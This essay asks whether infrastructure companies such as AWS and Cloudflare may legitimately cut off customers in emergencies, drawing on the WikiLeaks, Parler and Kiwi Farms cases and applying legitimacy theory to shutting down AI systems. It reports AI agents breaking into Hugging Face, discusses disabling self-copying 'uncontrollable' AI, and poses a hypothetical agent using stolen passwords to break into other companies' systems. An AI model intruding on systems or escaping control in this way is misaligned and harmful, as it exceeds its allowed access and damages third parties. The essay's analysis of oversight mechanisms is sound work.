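# Should infrastructure companies act as emergency regulators of the internet and AI?

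## Infrastructure companies and what they can switch off

Internet infrastructure companies sell the services that keep websites, apps and AI systems running and reachable. They rent out servers and processors, keep copies of web pages close to the people reading them, sell domain names and run the cables that carry the traffic. Few people deal with them directly. Someone who posts on a social network knows the network and perhaps their phone company, but the post also depends on several other firms, any of which can withdraw its service.

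Engineers picture the internet as a stack of layers. *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation* (Goodman, 2024) simplifies the stack to two. The application layer consists of the services people use directly, such as social networks, websites and chatbots. The infrastructure layer consists of the services that keep those applications reachable: hosting, computing power, content delivery, domain names and network access. Infrastructure providers sell these lower-layer services, and they engage in infrastructure moderation when they refuse or withdraw them because of what a customer publishes or does. Under the older division of labour, such judgements were left to the companies running the applications. The network was supposed to carry everyone's data without discriminating between kinds of data, which engineers call the end-to-end principle.

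### From the app down to the cable

At the top of the stack, a platform such as Facebook can delete one post without affecting the rest of the user's account. App stores fall between the layers. Apple and Google cannot delete a post inside another company's app, but they decide whether people can download the app, and they use that power to set conditions. Apple, for instance, requires any app that carries users' posts to have a filter for objectionable material and a way to report it.

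A hosting company, often a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, rents out the servers on which a website or app runs. Individual posts sit inside the customer's own software, so the host ordinarily acts against the customer's account. But AWS told a US senator in a written answer that most abuse cases end with the customer removing the material, and that when it has to suspend something, its staff try to disable only the resource at fault, such as one server or storage area. For a company with many separate projects, this is much less disruptive than losing the account, but it may make little difference to a social network that keeps everybody's posts on the same machines.

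A compute provider rents out the processors on which AI systems are trained and run. Many are the same cloud companies with different equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised chips. The provider can cut off a customer or a single job running on its machines. From billing records and basic data on hardware use, it could probably work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. It could not check what data the customer is training on without direct access to the customer's code and data. A compute provider can therefore stop an AI system, but it is badly placed to identify and block a single harmful answer.

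A content delivery network (CDN) stores copies of a site's pages on servers around the world, so that readers can load them from a server nearby. Companies such as Cloudflare sell this together with protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which attackers send a site so much artificial traffic that its servers fail. If a CDN drops a customer, the site's own servers can keep running, but a site that people want to attack may soon go offline. Cloudflare stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a trolling forum, on 3 September 2022, citing an immediate threat to human life. Goodman recounts that campaigners then took the forum offline with a DDoS attack, and it stayed down until it found another provider.

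Registrars such as GoDaddy and Tucows sell domain names, the addresses people type into a browser. A registrar can disable only a whole domain, so a site can lose its name over one abusive page. The pages themselves survive, because the domain name system (DNS) only translates a name into the numerical address of a server. When the DNS company EveryDNS stopped doing this for WikiLeaks in December 2010, hardly any ordinary reader would have known the numerical address, though The Next Web's *Wikileaks is reportedly down worldwide as DNS services pulled* (2010) noted that the servers could still be reached there.

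Internet service providers (ISPs) such as Comcast and Verizon supply the physical connection. An ISP can refuse someone access or block a website for its subscribers in one region. It can also filter unencrypted traffic for particular words or images using deep packet inspection, a technique for examining traffic as it passes. ISPs typically do these things because a government has told them to.

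*Should information flows be controlled by the Internet plumbers?* (2021), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, repeats Georgia Evans's rule of thumb that the deeper in the stack a company sits, the less precise and more extreme its actions against harmful content. That is roughly right from the platform down to the registrar. It fits ISPs less well, since they can filter quite finely if they are willing to inspect their subscribers' traffic. Whether companies lower in the stack should stay out of such decisions altogether because their tools are blunt is a separate question.

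### Acceptable use policies, and two customers of AWS

Infrastructure providers normally drop customers without going to court first. They rely on their acceptable use policies, the contract terms that let them suspend or drop anyone who uses the service in prohibited ways. These policies tend to be short and broad. AWS's July 2021 policy prohibited encouraging "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm" without specifying what counts as serious harm. Oracle's terms prohibit promoting "unwelcome or unsociable activities". In May 2020, a group of domain registrars and registries agreed on a narrower approach, though most registrars have not signed up to it. The group would act against malware, phishing and similar technical abuse but generally not against website content, with exceptions for threats to human life such as child sexual abuse material or specific and credible incitement to violence.

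AWS has twice invoked its terms against well-known customers. The first was WikiLeaks, a publisher of leaked documents, which began releasing American diplomatic cables in late November 2010. According to the internet-monitoring company Netcraft, WikiLeaks had rented AWS servers since October and ran the cables site on them from its launch. On Tuesday 30 November, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Senator Joe Lieberman, contacted Amazon. CT Mirror (2010) reported that they left questions with a press secretary, including "Are there plans to take the site ..." Amazon called back the next morning to say that WikiLeaks was no longer on its servers. In the committee's press release, *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*, Lieberman then called on every other company hosting the site to stop hosting it too.

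Amazon denied that the inquiry had prompted its decision. Its full statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), said that AWS customers had to control the rights to their content and that the content must not injure anyone. AWS said WikiLeaks plainly did not control the rights to the classified cables, and that it was not credible that anyone had redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to keep innocent people safe. Boing Boing did not believe this explanation because of who had just called Amazon. The timing fits government pressure, meaning official requests or threats that push a firm to act without a legal order, but doesn't prove that pressure was the cause. AWS's statement did not mention any advance warning to WikiLeaks. *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (Hennigan, 2010) reports that WikiLeaks announced on Twitter that Amazon had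 "ousted" it. The site was unavailable until WikiLeaks redirected its traffic to a host in Sweden and then to a second one in France, after which Netcraft measured good response times.

Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told PBS that Amazon, as a private party, had a right to decide what it published. But he found it disappointing that the company would take down political speech under informal pressure.

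The Parler case came ten years later. Parler was a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as little content as possible. It had been an AWS customer since June 2018 and by January 2021 was paying more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News. On 6 January, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. That week Amazon employees publicly called for AWS to drop Parler, several complained to management, and a petition demanding the same gathered thousands of signatures. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, AWS had already flagged 98 posts that it said clearly encouraged violence. Parler later acknowledged a backlog of some 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

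AWS gave Parler a little over a day's notice. On Saturday 9 January it wrote that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, and the network went offline that night. Parler sued the next morning, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. The contract did contain that clause, but the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had against any customer in breach.

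On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein, a federal judge in Seattle, declined to order Parler's service restored. In her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021), she observed that Parler had not denied that posts on its network broke the policy. She also pointed out that the case did not concern constitutional free speech rights, because First Amendment rights exist only against government. The ruling was preliminary, so she did not decide who would win at trial. She also made no finding on Parler's claim that the cut-off threatened it with "extinction".

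Parler's chief executive had told users to expect about a week offline. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that on the day of the ruling Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, through a Russian-owned service. WikiLeaks had recovered much faster. A network that claimed 15 million accounts is presumably harder to move than an archive of documents. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores.

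### Deciding before anyone has ruled

In its email, AWS told Parler, in language a public authority might use, that it posed "a very real risk to public safety". An emergency regulator is whoever decides, under time pressure and before any court or agency has ruled, that an activity must stop, and makes it stop. AWS fits this definition in the Parler case. It acted days after the riot, fearing more violence, before any court had considered the matter, and the network went offline. Cloudflare fits it in the Kiwi Farms case, although it was attackers who took the site offline. WikiLeaks is a less clear example. AWS cited danger to people, but it also complained about who held the rights to the documents, and it is hard to say why it had to act quickly, unless the pressure came from the Senate.

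Obeying a court order is different, because the court has made the decision. Cloudflare was in that position when an Italian court ordered it to remove a site that infringed copyright. OVH, the French host to which WikiLeaks moved, asked a judge on its own initiative whether it could lawfully host the site. Its general manager said that closing a site was up to the courts, not politicians or OVH.

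Protecting its own network is a different reason for a company to cut off a customer. EveryDNS gave WikiLeaks 24 hours' notice before it stopped directing readers to wikileaks.org. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Stays Visible, But Is Net Closing In?* (2010) quoted the company's explanation that attacks on WikiLeaks endangered the system on which almost 500,000 other websites depended. There is reason to doubt this explanation, since it came in the same week as Lieberman's appeal. But EveryDNS claimed only to be protecting its equipment and its other customers, not the public at large.

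Platform moderation can be just as hurried, but a platform that deletes a post is applying its own rules on its own pages, and the author can publish it elsewhere. When AWS suspended Parler, it took another company's entire service offline, including for users who had broken no rules.

### When the activity is an AI system

An AI emergency occurs when an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm that its operator is not stopping. The operator may not have noticed, may have lost control of the system, or may want the harm. Such emergencies became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

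An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until somebody loads it onto processors. To affect anything beyond those processors, it needs a network connection and usually accounts, such as one with a cloud company that will rent it more machines. Infrastructure companies supply the processors, connections and accounts, and can withdraw them. The domain registrar probably matters least, since software can reach a server by its numerical address. No compute provider can switch off some systems, because smaller models run on computers that people own.

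In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed an enforcement role for compute providers that might include disabling "uncontrollable" AI systems, such as one that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. They mainly had in mind providers helping to enforce public rules through steps laid down in advance, such as informing a regulator or limiting the customer's access, though they also mention providers' own terms of service. A provider that switched off a system on its own judgement, with no regulator to inform, would be doing considerably more.

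The compute provider is often not the company that developed the model. OpenAI, for example, has rented computing power from Microsoft to train its models, and Anthropic has rented it from Amazon and Google. The developer controls the model's weights and can act more precisely than the compute provider. It can retrain the model, withdraw one version or block one user, while the provider can stop the job or close the account. But if someone copies the weights to servers elsewhere, the developer's controls no longer reach the copy, and whoever runs those servers is in a better position to stop it. Meta and Google train models in their own data centres, so if one of those models goes wrong, the company that can cut off its computing power is also its developer.

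AWS had a contract that let it cut Parler off overnight, and a judge found insufficient reason to intervene at that early stage of the case. Parler's users had not signed that contract. Most people who depend on an AI system that a compute provider shuts down, or who are harmed because the provider leaves it running, would not have signed the provider's contract either. Can an unelected company have the right to make such a decision in an emergency, especially one caused by an out-of-control AI system, and if so, on what conditions?

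## What would make a private emergency decision legitimate?

Judge Rothstein's order meant that AWS did not have to take Parler back while the case went on. She had no reason to consider whether a hosting company should be making such decisions. Philosophers call this a question of normative legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy in this sense as the right to rule, which means making rules and using penalties or benefits to secure compliance. The paper covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which issue rules without being governments. Keohane later adapted its standards for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, a description that fits the infrastructure layer fairly well.

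Having this right is different from being believed to have it, though people often confuse the two. The petition against Parler shows that AWS's decision had some public support, but not that AWS had the right to make it. *Lawless*, a book on technology companies by the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor, traces legitimacy to a common acceptance that those who exert power over us have the right to do so. Acceptance matters a great deal in practice, because an institution that nobody accepts will not last long, but people can be wrong about who has the right to exert power.

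Legality doesn't make a decision legitimate either. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states created it by lawful treaty. Many of those states abuse their own citizens, and a government that has no right to rule can't give that right to an international body. The law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, for reasons that have little to do with whether they choose well. Kevin Bankston, for example, said Amazon had a right to drop WikiLeaks but objected to how it had used that right.

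Legitimacy depends on whether other people have reason to go along with a decision before they have checked its merits for themselves. Buchanan and Keohane call such a reason content-independent, and give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules, including the ones they think are useless. A good outcome is therefore not enough to make a decision legitimate. A passer-by who smashes a car window to free an overheating child has done the right thing, but has not gained authority over the car park.

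In an AI emergency, the legitimacy of a private decision could matter within the hour. Suppose one compute provider suspends a dangerous system and the operator tries to move it to another. The second provider has little time to examine the evidence, but it needs to know whether it should respect the first provider's suspension.

A small hosting company with plenty of competitors doesn't seem to rule anybody when it refuses a customer. It owns the machines and may decline to let some people use them, much as a printer may turn away a pamphlet. If the company only wants no part in a customer's conduct, it achieves that once the customer leaves. But an emergency regulator wants the conduct to stop wherever it is happening, so it has to claim more than a right to choose its own customers.

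### Good results and who gets a say

The simplest defence of a company that claims broader authority is that it gets results. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, called this output legitimacy, meaning that an institution governs effectively for the people. He contrasted it with input legitimacy, which comes from the people's participation. Voters didn't choose the cloud companies, so their defenders tend to rely on output legitimacy.

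Results also matter in Buchanan and Keohane's account, where comparative benefit is one of three main criteria for legitimacy. An institution should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too difficult or expensive. Legitimacy therefore depends partly on who else could do the job. A compute provider may be the best available decision-maker when nobody else can reach the machines, but lose that claim once a competent public agency can act as quickly.

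Results are hard to verify in an emergency. If the provider cuts off a system in time, nobody sees the harm the system would have done, and the provider will naturally think it prevented a disaster. Even a good record would only show that the arrangement was useful, not why this particular company was entitled to run it.

Even if no one else can act in an emergency, it doesn't follow that the company must. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. A duty needs some further argument, and so does the authority to carry it out. The ability to switch off a server is a reason to ask its owner for help, but it doesn't establish who should decide when to switch the server off.

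Companies could try to gain input legitimacy by asking people, as Facebook did. In 2009 it promised its users binding votes on changes to its terms, provided that more than 30% of active users took part. According to Suzor's *Digital constitutionalism* (2016), Facebook had abandoned the binding votes and changed its privacy policy by late 2012. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88% were opposed, but the voters made up less than 1% of more than a billion users. A compute provider would find it even harder to gain legitimacy this way, because most of the people it might protect or harm have no account with it.

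The people affected by an emergency decision could have a say through somebody else, but it matters who represents them. Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into three parts: standards to meet, information about whether the institution has met them, and someone able to penalize it if it hasn't. They point out that the World Bank had all three but answered mainly to its largest donors. Cloud companies are accountable in a similar way. Shareholders and large customers can punish them for bad decisions, and governments can put pressure on them. A hospital patient whose records become unreachable when a supplier loses its servers can do very little to hold the cloud company accountable.

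There is no time to hold a consultation while an AI system is breaking into other people's computers, so participation has to come earlier, when the company or a legislature writes the rules, or afterwards, when somebody examines what happened.

### Rules, and power without them

Legitimacy also depends on what happens between the consultation and the result. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this throughput and judges it by its effectiveness, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. A bad process can undermine a shutdown that was otherwise right, because outsiders will reasonably wonder whether the company had another motive. Amazon faced this suspicion when it stopped hosting WikiLeaks. However, a good process can't justify a shutdown that hurts more people than it helps.

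Suzor offers a more detailed test of process, drawn from the rule of law. He argues that people should judge private governance by whether it is consensual, transparent, equally applied, relatively stable and fairly enforced, and whether it respects human rights. He then checked the terms of service of 15 large English-language social media platforms against these criteria. Most reserved a right to close accounts at any time, for any reason or none. Even Facebook's terms, the most generous, allowed it to stop serving anyone who broke the "letter or spirit" of its rules or created legal risk for it. About half the platforms promised to tell users when the terms changed.

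Suzor found that platforms' terms of service mostly give companies powers rather than limit them, whereas a constitution does both. Those terms are now ten years old and came from platforms, not cloud hosts, but the same basic problem applies to hosts. The terms of AWS and Oracle are so broad that a customer who reads every word still cannot predict when the company will act.

Suzor accepts that there can be good reasons for decisions to be less than fully predictable or accountable. A provider that published exactly how it detects dangerous AI systems might help people evade detection. But it could publish what conduct will lead to a suspension without revealing how it detects that conduct.

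Written rules are not much use if the company ignores them. Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of institutional integrity concerns the gap between what an institution says and what it does. They cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A host with the same fault would suspend small customers, citing public safety, but delay acting against its largest one. Outsiders could rarely prove this, since they don't see the cases in which the host did nothing. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest using openness as a proxy, and would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it.

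The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and nobody would stop him. Pettit's objection applies even to a hosting company with a spotless record. If it could drop any customer for any reason, it has power over all of them, including those it treats well, and they may start to avoid whatever they think would annoy it.

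This objection can be taken too far. Landlords, employers and banks also have some discretion over the people who deal with them, and few of us think every such relationship is comparable to slavery. It matters how much discretion the company has and how hard it is to leave. If a customer can move to another host in an afternoon, the first host's whims are a nuisance. But the customer depends on that host's goodwill if moving takes months or other hosts are likely to follow its decision. Pettit's argument gives a reason to want limits that the company cannot lift by itself, even where its staff are competent and mean well.

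Buchanan and Keohane's remaining criterion, minimal moral acceptability, requires only that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. A cloud host would rarely fail this test, though it might if it didn't check what systems were for and kept shutting down ones that hospitals relied on.

### Did the customer agree to it?

Companies can respond to much of this by saying that customers agreed to suspension in advance when they signed a contract allowing it. If that argument works, most of the theory is unnecessary, because consent is about the best basis for authority there is.

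Contractual consent is most convincing for the largest customers. An AI developer that rents tens of thousands of chips has lawyers who read the contract and may be able to change it. If the developer negotiates a clause that says when the compute provider may stop a training run, it can hardly complain when the provider uses that clause as written. Social media users are in a weaker position because, as Suzor points out, they rarely read the terms, struggle to value rights they might need one day, and can't easily leave. He doubts that anyone assents to the fine print "in any real sense". A small company that opens a cloud account with a credit card is probably closer to the social media user than to the AI developer.

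Even a customer with good lawyers may have little choice. Buchanan and Keohane discuss weak countries that join the WTO because staying out would do them too much harm. Such a country signs the treaty, but its consent is not voluntary enough to make the WTO's authority over it legitimate. Something similar may be true of a developer that needs more processors than all but a few companies can supply, especially if those companies offer similar terms. The contract is still legally binding, but it carries less moral weight than one the developer could comfortably have refused.

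The terms the customer agreed to also matter. From a clause that allows suspension when a system attacks other computers, the customer can tell what could lead to suspension. Agreeing to a clause that allows suspension for any reason is poor evidence that the customer accepted a particular suspension, because the company decides the grounds later.

A larger problem is that the contract has only two parties, which leaves out people such as Parler's users. Third parties almost never consent to what businesses do, and a bakery's regulars have no right to be consulted if it closes. But the bakery doesn't claim to be closing to protect the public. Once a company says it is acting for the public's safety, the public can reasonably ask what the company knew and how it weighed their interests.

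A shutdown can harm third parties who never consented to it, but the people an AI system is harming never agreed that the provider could leave it running either. If the absence of consent ruled out a shutdown, it would also rule out inaction, and the provider would have no permissible choice. So consent can justify a suspension to a customer who had a real choice and agreed to a reasonably specific clause, but it doesn't determine what the provider owes everyone else.

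### Who declares the emergency, and who ends it

Governments have faced a similar problem for much longer. In a crisis, they want someone who can act without waiting for the usual procedures and who will stop afterwards. The Roman Republic's solution was the dictatorship, an office with great powers and a short term. Its main safeguard was that one part of the state decided there was an emergency and somebody else received the power to deal with it, so the dictator did not appoint himself. *The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) starts its typology of emergency powers from this model.

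In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Rossiter compared crisis government in the United States, Britain, France and Weimar Germany, and concluded that democracies sometimes need exceptional powers to survive. He set eleven conditions on those powers, including that whoever will hold them should not decide when the emergency begins or ends. The government should provide for the end of the powers before using them. The holder should act under law, change no more than the crisis requires and answer for every action afterwards. When the crisis ends, things should return as nearly as possible to how they were.

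The German case shows how written rules can themselves undermine separation. Article 48 of the constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore order, and parliament could demand that he revoke his measures. But the president could dissolve parliament. William Quirk, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, calls this the drafters' "fatal mistake", though he doesn't think better drafting would have saved the republic. A company would repeat the mistake on a small scale if it set up an appeals panel whose members it could dismiss.

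Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, a 2010 article that shares Rossiter's title, argue that the United States has drifted away from the Roman pattern. The president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them and usually never repeals them, so they can be used later in quite different situations. Levinson and Balkin also describe "distributed dictatorships", expert bodies with broad powers whose decisions nobody can review in time, such as the Centers for Disease Control when it imposes a quarantine. A compute provider that shut down AI systems on its own judgement would resemble one of these bodies, except that Congress did not create it.

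Researchers already apply the theory of emergency powers outside the state. *Emergency powers of international organizations* studies how bodies such as the World Health Organization expand their authority by claiming exceptional necessity. When a company suspends a customer, the constitution stays in force and the courts remain open, and these smaller stakes suggest looser standards. But there is still reason to separate the roles, because someone who benefits from an emergency power, or is simply frightened, is not the best judge of whether the emergency is real.

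Informal pressures, as well as formal roles, can hold power in check. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* objects to the idea of a clean switch from normal rules to exceptional ones, and treats institutions and laws as only some of the constraints on power. For a cloud company, the others would include its staff, the press and customers who might leave. These groups can also push a company to use its power rather than restrain it, as when Amazon employees joined the demands that AWS cut Parler off.

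When AWS took Parler offline, it both declared the emergency and acted on it. Parler could go to court, but the judge considered its legal claims, not whether the emergency was real enough to justify the shutdown.

Separating the roles can slow the response, because it takes time to reach a second decision-maker, and an AI system could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Levinson and Balkin propose that governments design the structure in advance, even though nobody can foresee the emergency itself. A company could likewise decide beforehand what will count as an emergency and who can overrule the company the next day.

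### Three hosts and one workload

Suppose a delivery company runs an AI agent on processors rented from a hosting company. The agent books drivers, including some for pharmacies. One night it starts using stolen passwords to break into other companies' systems, and nobody at the delivery company answers the phone. After twenty minutes the hosting company suspends the agent. The break-ins stop, but some patients get their medicines late.

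This could happen at three hosts with the same evidence and the same contract clause allowing suspension for harmful use. Host A acts because the manager on duty decides that the agent is dangerous. Host B acts under a rule it published a year ago, which requires it to suspend any workload that its logs show attacking outside systems if the operator hasn't responded within fifteen minutes. Host C acts because a public agency, using a power that a legislature gave it, has declared an emergency and ordered hosts to suspend this agent. None of the three has set an end date for the suspension.

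| | Host A: own judgement | Host B: published trigger | Host C: public declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the suspension stop the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could the customer have known the rule? | Only in general terms | Yes | If the agency had published its criteria |
| Did the host have to act as it did? | No | Only by its own promise | Yes |
| Did someone else declare the emergency? | No | No | Yes |
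| Did the people affected have a say? | No | If the host consulted them | Indirectly, if they can vote for the legislature |
| Can an outsider review whether the emergency was real? | Not under this arrangement | Not under this arrangement | Probably, in court |
| Does the suspension expire by itself? | No | No | No |

The three hosts did the same thing and got the same result, so a theory based only on output could not tell them apart. The differences are clearer if the decision was wrong. Suppose the break-ins were an authorised security test and the paperwork had gone to the wrong address. Host A can say only that its manager did his best. Host B can show that the agent met the published conditions, and can now change them to allow for authorised tests. Host C can refer the customer to the agency, which has to defend its declaration.

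Host B's trigger makes favouritism harder because it fixes the rule before anyone knows which customer will be affected. But Host B still declares the emergency, since it wrote the rule, reads the logs and decides whether they show an attack. It could also quietly ignore the trigger when a valuable customer sets it off. These problems matter less the more the trigger relies on facts that someone else can check later, so "attempted to log in to 500 outside machines" is a better trigger than "uncontrollable".

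Host C looks best, but only because the agency had legal power and used it in time. If an official had only phoned to suggest that it act, Host C would have been in much the same position as Amazon after the call from Lieberman's staff. It would have made its own decision under pressure, with no declaration for anyone to challenge. And if the agency had taken six hours, Host A might have prevented far more harm than Host C.

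Host A still has a partial defense. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can fail some of their criteria and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances, if there is no feasible alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct its faults. A host facing a kind of emergency nobody had anticipated might qualify once. That excuse is much weaker if the host improvises again the next year without having written a rule or invited a review.

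Urgency can also excuse a host for acting without permission or on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't excuse later failures, such as refusing to give reasons the following week or keeping the agent offline a month later with nobody outside the company reviewing the case.

Buchanan and Keohane treat their criteria as what the philosopher John Rawls called counting principles. The more criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The same approach works for the seven tests below, as long as nobody uses the need for speed during an emergency to excuse failures afterward.

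1. **Basis of authority.** What entitles the company to stop this activity? A law or a public body's order is a stronger basis than a specific contract term, which is stronger than mere control of the machines.
2. **Competence.** Can the company tell what the system is doing, and is it likely that switching it off will reduce the harm?
3. **Fixed trigger.** Did someone publish the conditions for acting before the emergency, in terms that others can check afterwards?
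4. **Proportionality.** Did the company take the narrowest step that would work, and consider the people who depend on the system?
5. **Openness.** Does the company give its reasons to the customer and report publicly on how it uses the power, including when it declines to act?
6. **Review.** Can someone whom the company cannot dismiss or overrule hear the case soon and reverse the decision?
7. **Expiry.** Does the suspension end on a set date unless someone other than the company renews it?

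## Should infrastructure companies decide what stays online at all?

The seven tests concern how a provider uses its power to cut customers off. Many internet scholars and civil liberties lawyers think providers should hardly use that power at all. In their view, a company that sells domain names, bandwidth or hosting should serve every lawful customer alike and let platforms, legislatures and courts decide what comes down. They call this neutrality, or content agnosticism. The idea is much older than the internet. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told Stratechery that people around 1900 feared the owners of private infrastructure would not be neutral enough, and that this fear led to laws on common carriers such as railways and the telegraph.

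Goodman sets out three premises for neutrality before rejecting the conclusion. Infrastructure providers have blunt tools, so they take down lawful material along with the rest. The public rarely sees how they decide. Each intervention also makes them more vulnerable to government pressure. If the argument is sound, providers shouldn't decide whether to take a website down, even through a well-run process.

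### Who has to be neutral?

Supporters of neutrality disagree about which companies should be neutral. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) argued that basic internet services should be open to all, while social media companies need a different kind of regulation. In *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he counted the domain name system, broadband companies and caching services as basic services, and wanted governments to enforce non-discrimination by them.

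In *Remediating Social Media*, Bridy (2018) called for "layer-conscious" regulation, arguing that the layers of the network do different technical jobs. At the time, some activists wanted to make social networks carry everything, as network operators do. In an abstract posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, she pointed out that content neutrality rules had historically applied only at the network layer.

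Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, thinks that the further down the stack a company sits, the more legality should be its only test. Social networks amplify what people post, and nobody has a right to an audience, but an ISP controls whether someone can speak or listen online at all. In March 2021 he wrote that cloud hosts and payment companies fall in between, with more room to act than an ISP, but that they should be more reluctant to do so than a social network.

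In 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) changed its view of which infrastructure services should stay neutral. In its first post on Cloudflare's decision to drop Kiwi Farms, EFF included CDNs with ISPs and internet protocols as necessary infrastructure that should stay neutral, though it was less sure about DDoS protection. Later that year, EFF (2022) corrected its position, reserving the strictest neutrality for infrastructure with no meaningful alternative, such as submarine cables and the basic protocols. It placed payment processors, certificate authorities (which verify a website's identity) and app stores just below these, because few people can manage without them. It no longer included CDNs and security services, because a customer who loses one can nearly always find another. Kiwi Farms, for example, had come back online with the help of a free bot-detection tool, though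 its pages loaded slightly more slowly.

That large concession allows EFF to applaud Cloudflare for dropping Kiwi Farms and still support neutrality, but it puts EFF at odds with Balkin, who lists caching among the basic services. EFF's new test is more sensible than a rule based on layers alone, because it depends on what happens to the customer. But Kiwi Farms had people who could adapt open-source software. EFF had observed in its earlier post that sites based outside the global north, or with many users from marginalised communities, seldom have the same alternatives. So the same service may be essential to one customer and dispensable to another, as EFF accepts. A provider would have to work out which kind of customer it had before it knew whether it had to be neutral.

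EFF's revised list doesn't mention cloud hosts. By EFF's test, AWS was close to essential for Parler, which struggled to find a replacement, but much less so for WikiLeaks.

### Blunt tools

This problem is worst for domain companies because they can disable only a whole domain. CircleID's *Online Freedoms Safeguards Must Be Balanced With Free Expression* (2021) gives the example of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, which could lose its entire website over a single sentence. CircleID's *Looking Ahead ICANN's Upcoming Policy on DNS Abuse Mitigation* gives a hypothetical in which the New York Times loses its recipes and election coverage over one disputed article.

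These cases are hypothetical, but registrars and hosts have done much the same thing to less famous sites. In Techdirt's *Content Moderation Beyond Platforms*, EFF legal director Corynne McSherry wrote that some had shut down entire sites after copyright complaints about one document. When domain companies first released their framework on abuse in October 2019, they conceded that they had only "one blunt and disproportionate tool" against website content, according to CircleID's *Domain Registries and Registrars Release Joint Document on DNS* (2019).

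Cloud hosts too may be unable to cut off a single offender. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described a software company that rents Google's servers and has many customers, one of whom breaks the rules. Google may have no technical way to remove only that customer, so it tells the software company to deal with them.

Goodman would make this the normal procedure. The provider should notify whoever is closest to the content, then try lesser measures such as a temporary suspension, and withdraw its service only if those fail. It should act only on material that needs little context to judge, such as a specific and credible incitement to violence, and not on nudity or hate speech, which need more. It should also consider its market position, because a developer whose app Apple rejects has few other ways to distribute it, while a site owner dropped by GoDaddy can choose from hundreds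 of registrars.

This is good advice, and it would make blunt decisions rarer, but if the customer ignores every warning, the provider still has to choose between leaving everything up and taking everything down. How much harm a takedown does depends on what else the site carries. Taking down a newspaper over one article would be absurd. The loss is smaller if the site's owners set it up to escape responsibility for what people post there, which is how Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the forum 8chan. Cloudflare dropped 8chan in 2019 after a gunman who killed people at a Walmart in El Paso had posted his manifesto there.

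### Judging the customer's moderation

Goodman argues that a provider in this position is judging whether the platform does a reasonable job of moderating posts, rather than judging the posts individually. Borrowing from the legal scholar Christoph Busch, he calls the provider a "meta-moderator". The provider's terms of service set minimum standards of moderation, the platform applies its own rules above that minimum, and the provider steps in only if the platform falls short. Goodman offers Apple's rules for social apps as a model.

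Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Stratechery about a similar test. He didn't think Microsoft's cloud business should make decisions about individual posts, but it could ask whether a service had a responsible level of moderation. If a social network such as Gab replied that it had none and wanted none, Microsoft would say it was not comfortable hosting the network.

With meta-moderation, the host doesn't have to read millions of posts, and the customer can learn in advance what it has to do. This approach also fits the Parler case fairly well. AWS told the court that it had warned Parler repeatedly from November 2020, reviewed Parler's plan for dealing with violent posts, and concluded that the platform was unwilling and unable to remove them.

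But AWS had never published a minimum standard of moderation for Parler to meet. According to Goodman, none of the big hosting companies tells customers which moderation tools they must use. Without a standard, the provider has to decide under public pressure how much moderation is enough. Stripe kept serving Parler because, Collison said, nobody could know immediately whether the network was responsible for the riot. Prince wondered whether Parler was completely lawless or "just over their skis".

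Publishing a standard would solve that problem but worsen another, because everyone would have to meet the dominant provider's minimum. Twitter warned investors in its 2021 annual report that app store reviews could be hard to predict and might harm its business. Collison pointed out that if every company in the stack judged the moderation of the one above it, we would all end up "at the mercy of the content policies of our DNS providers".

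### Decisions the public rarely sees

People usually know whom to complain to when a social network deletes their post, but if the post disappears because a host or registrar dropped the site, they may never have heard of the company responsible. McSherry adds that users are subject to the terms of every company between them and their audience, and that many would avoid controversial subjects rather than find out what those terms allow.

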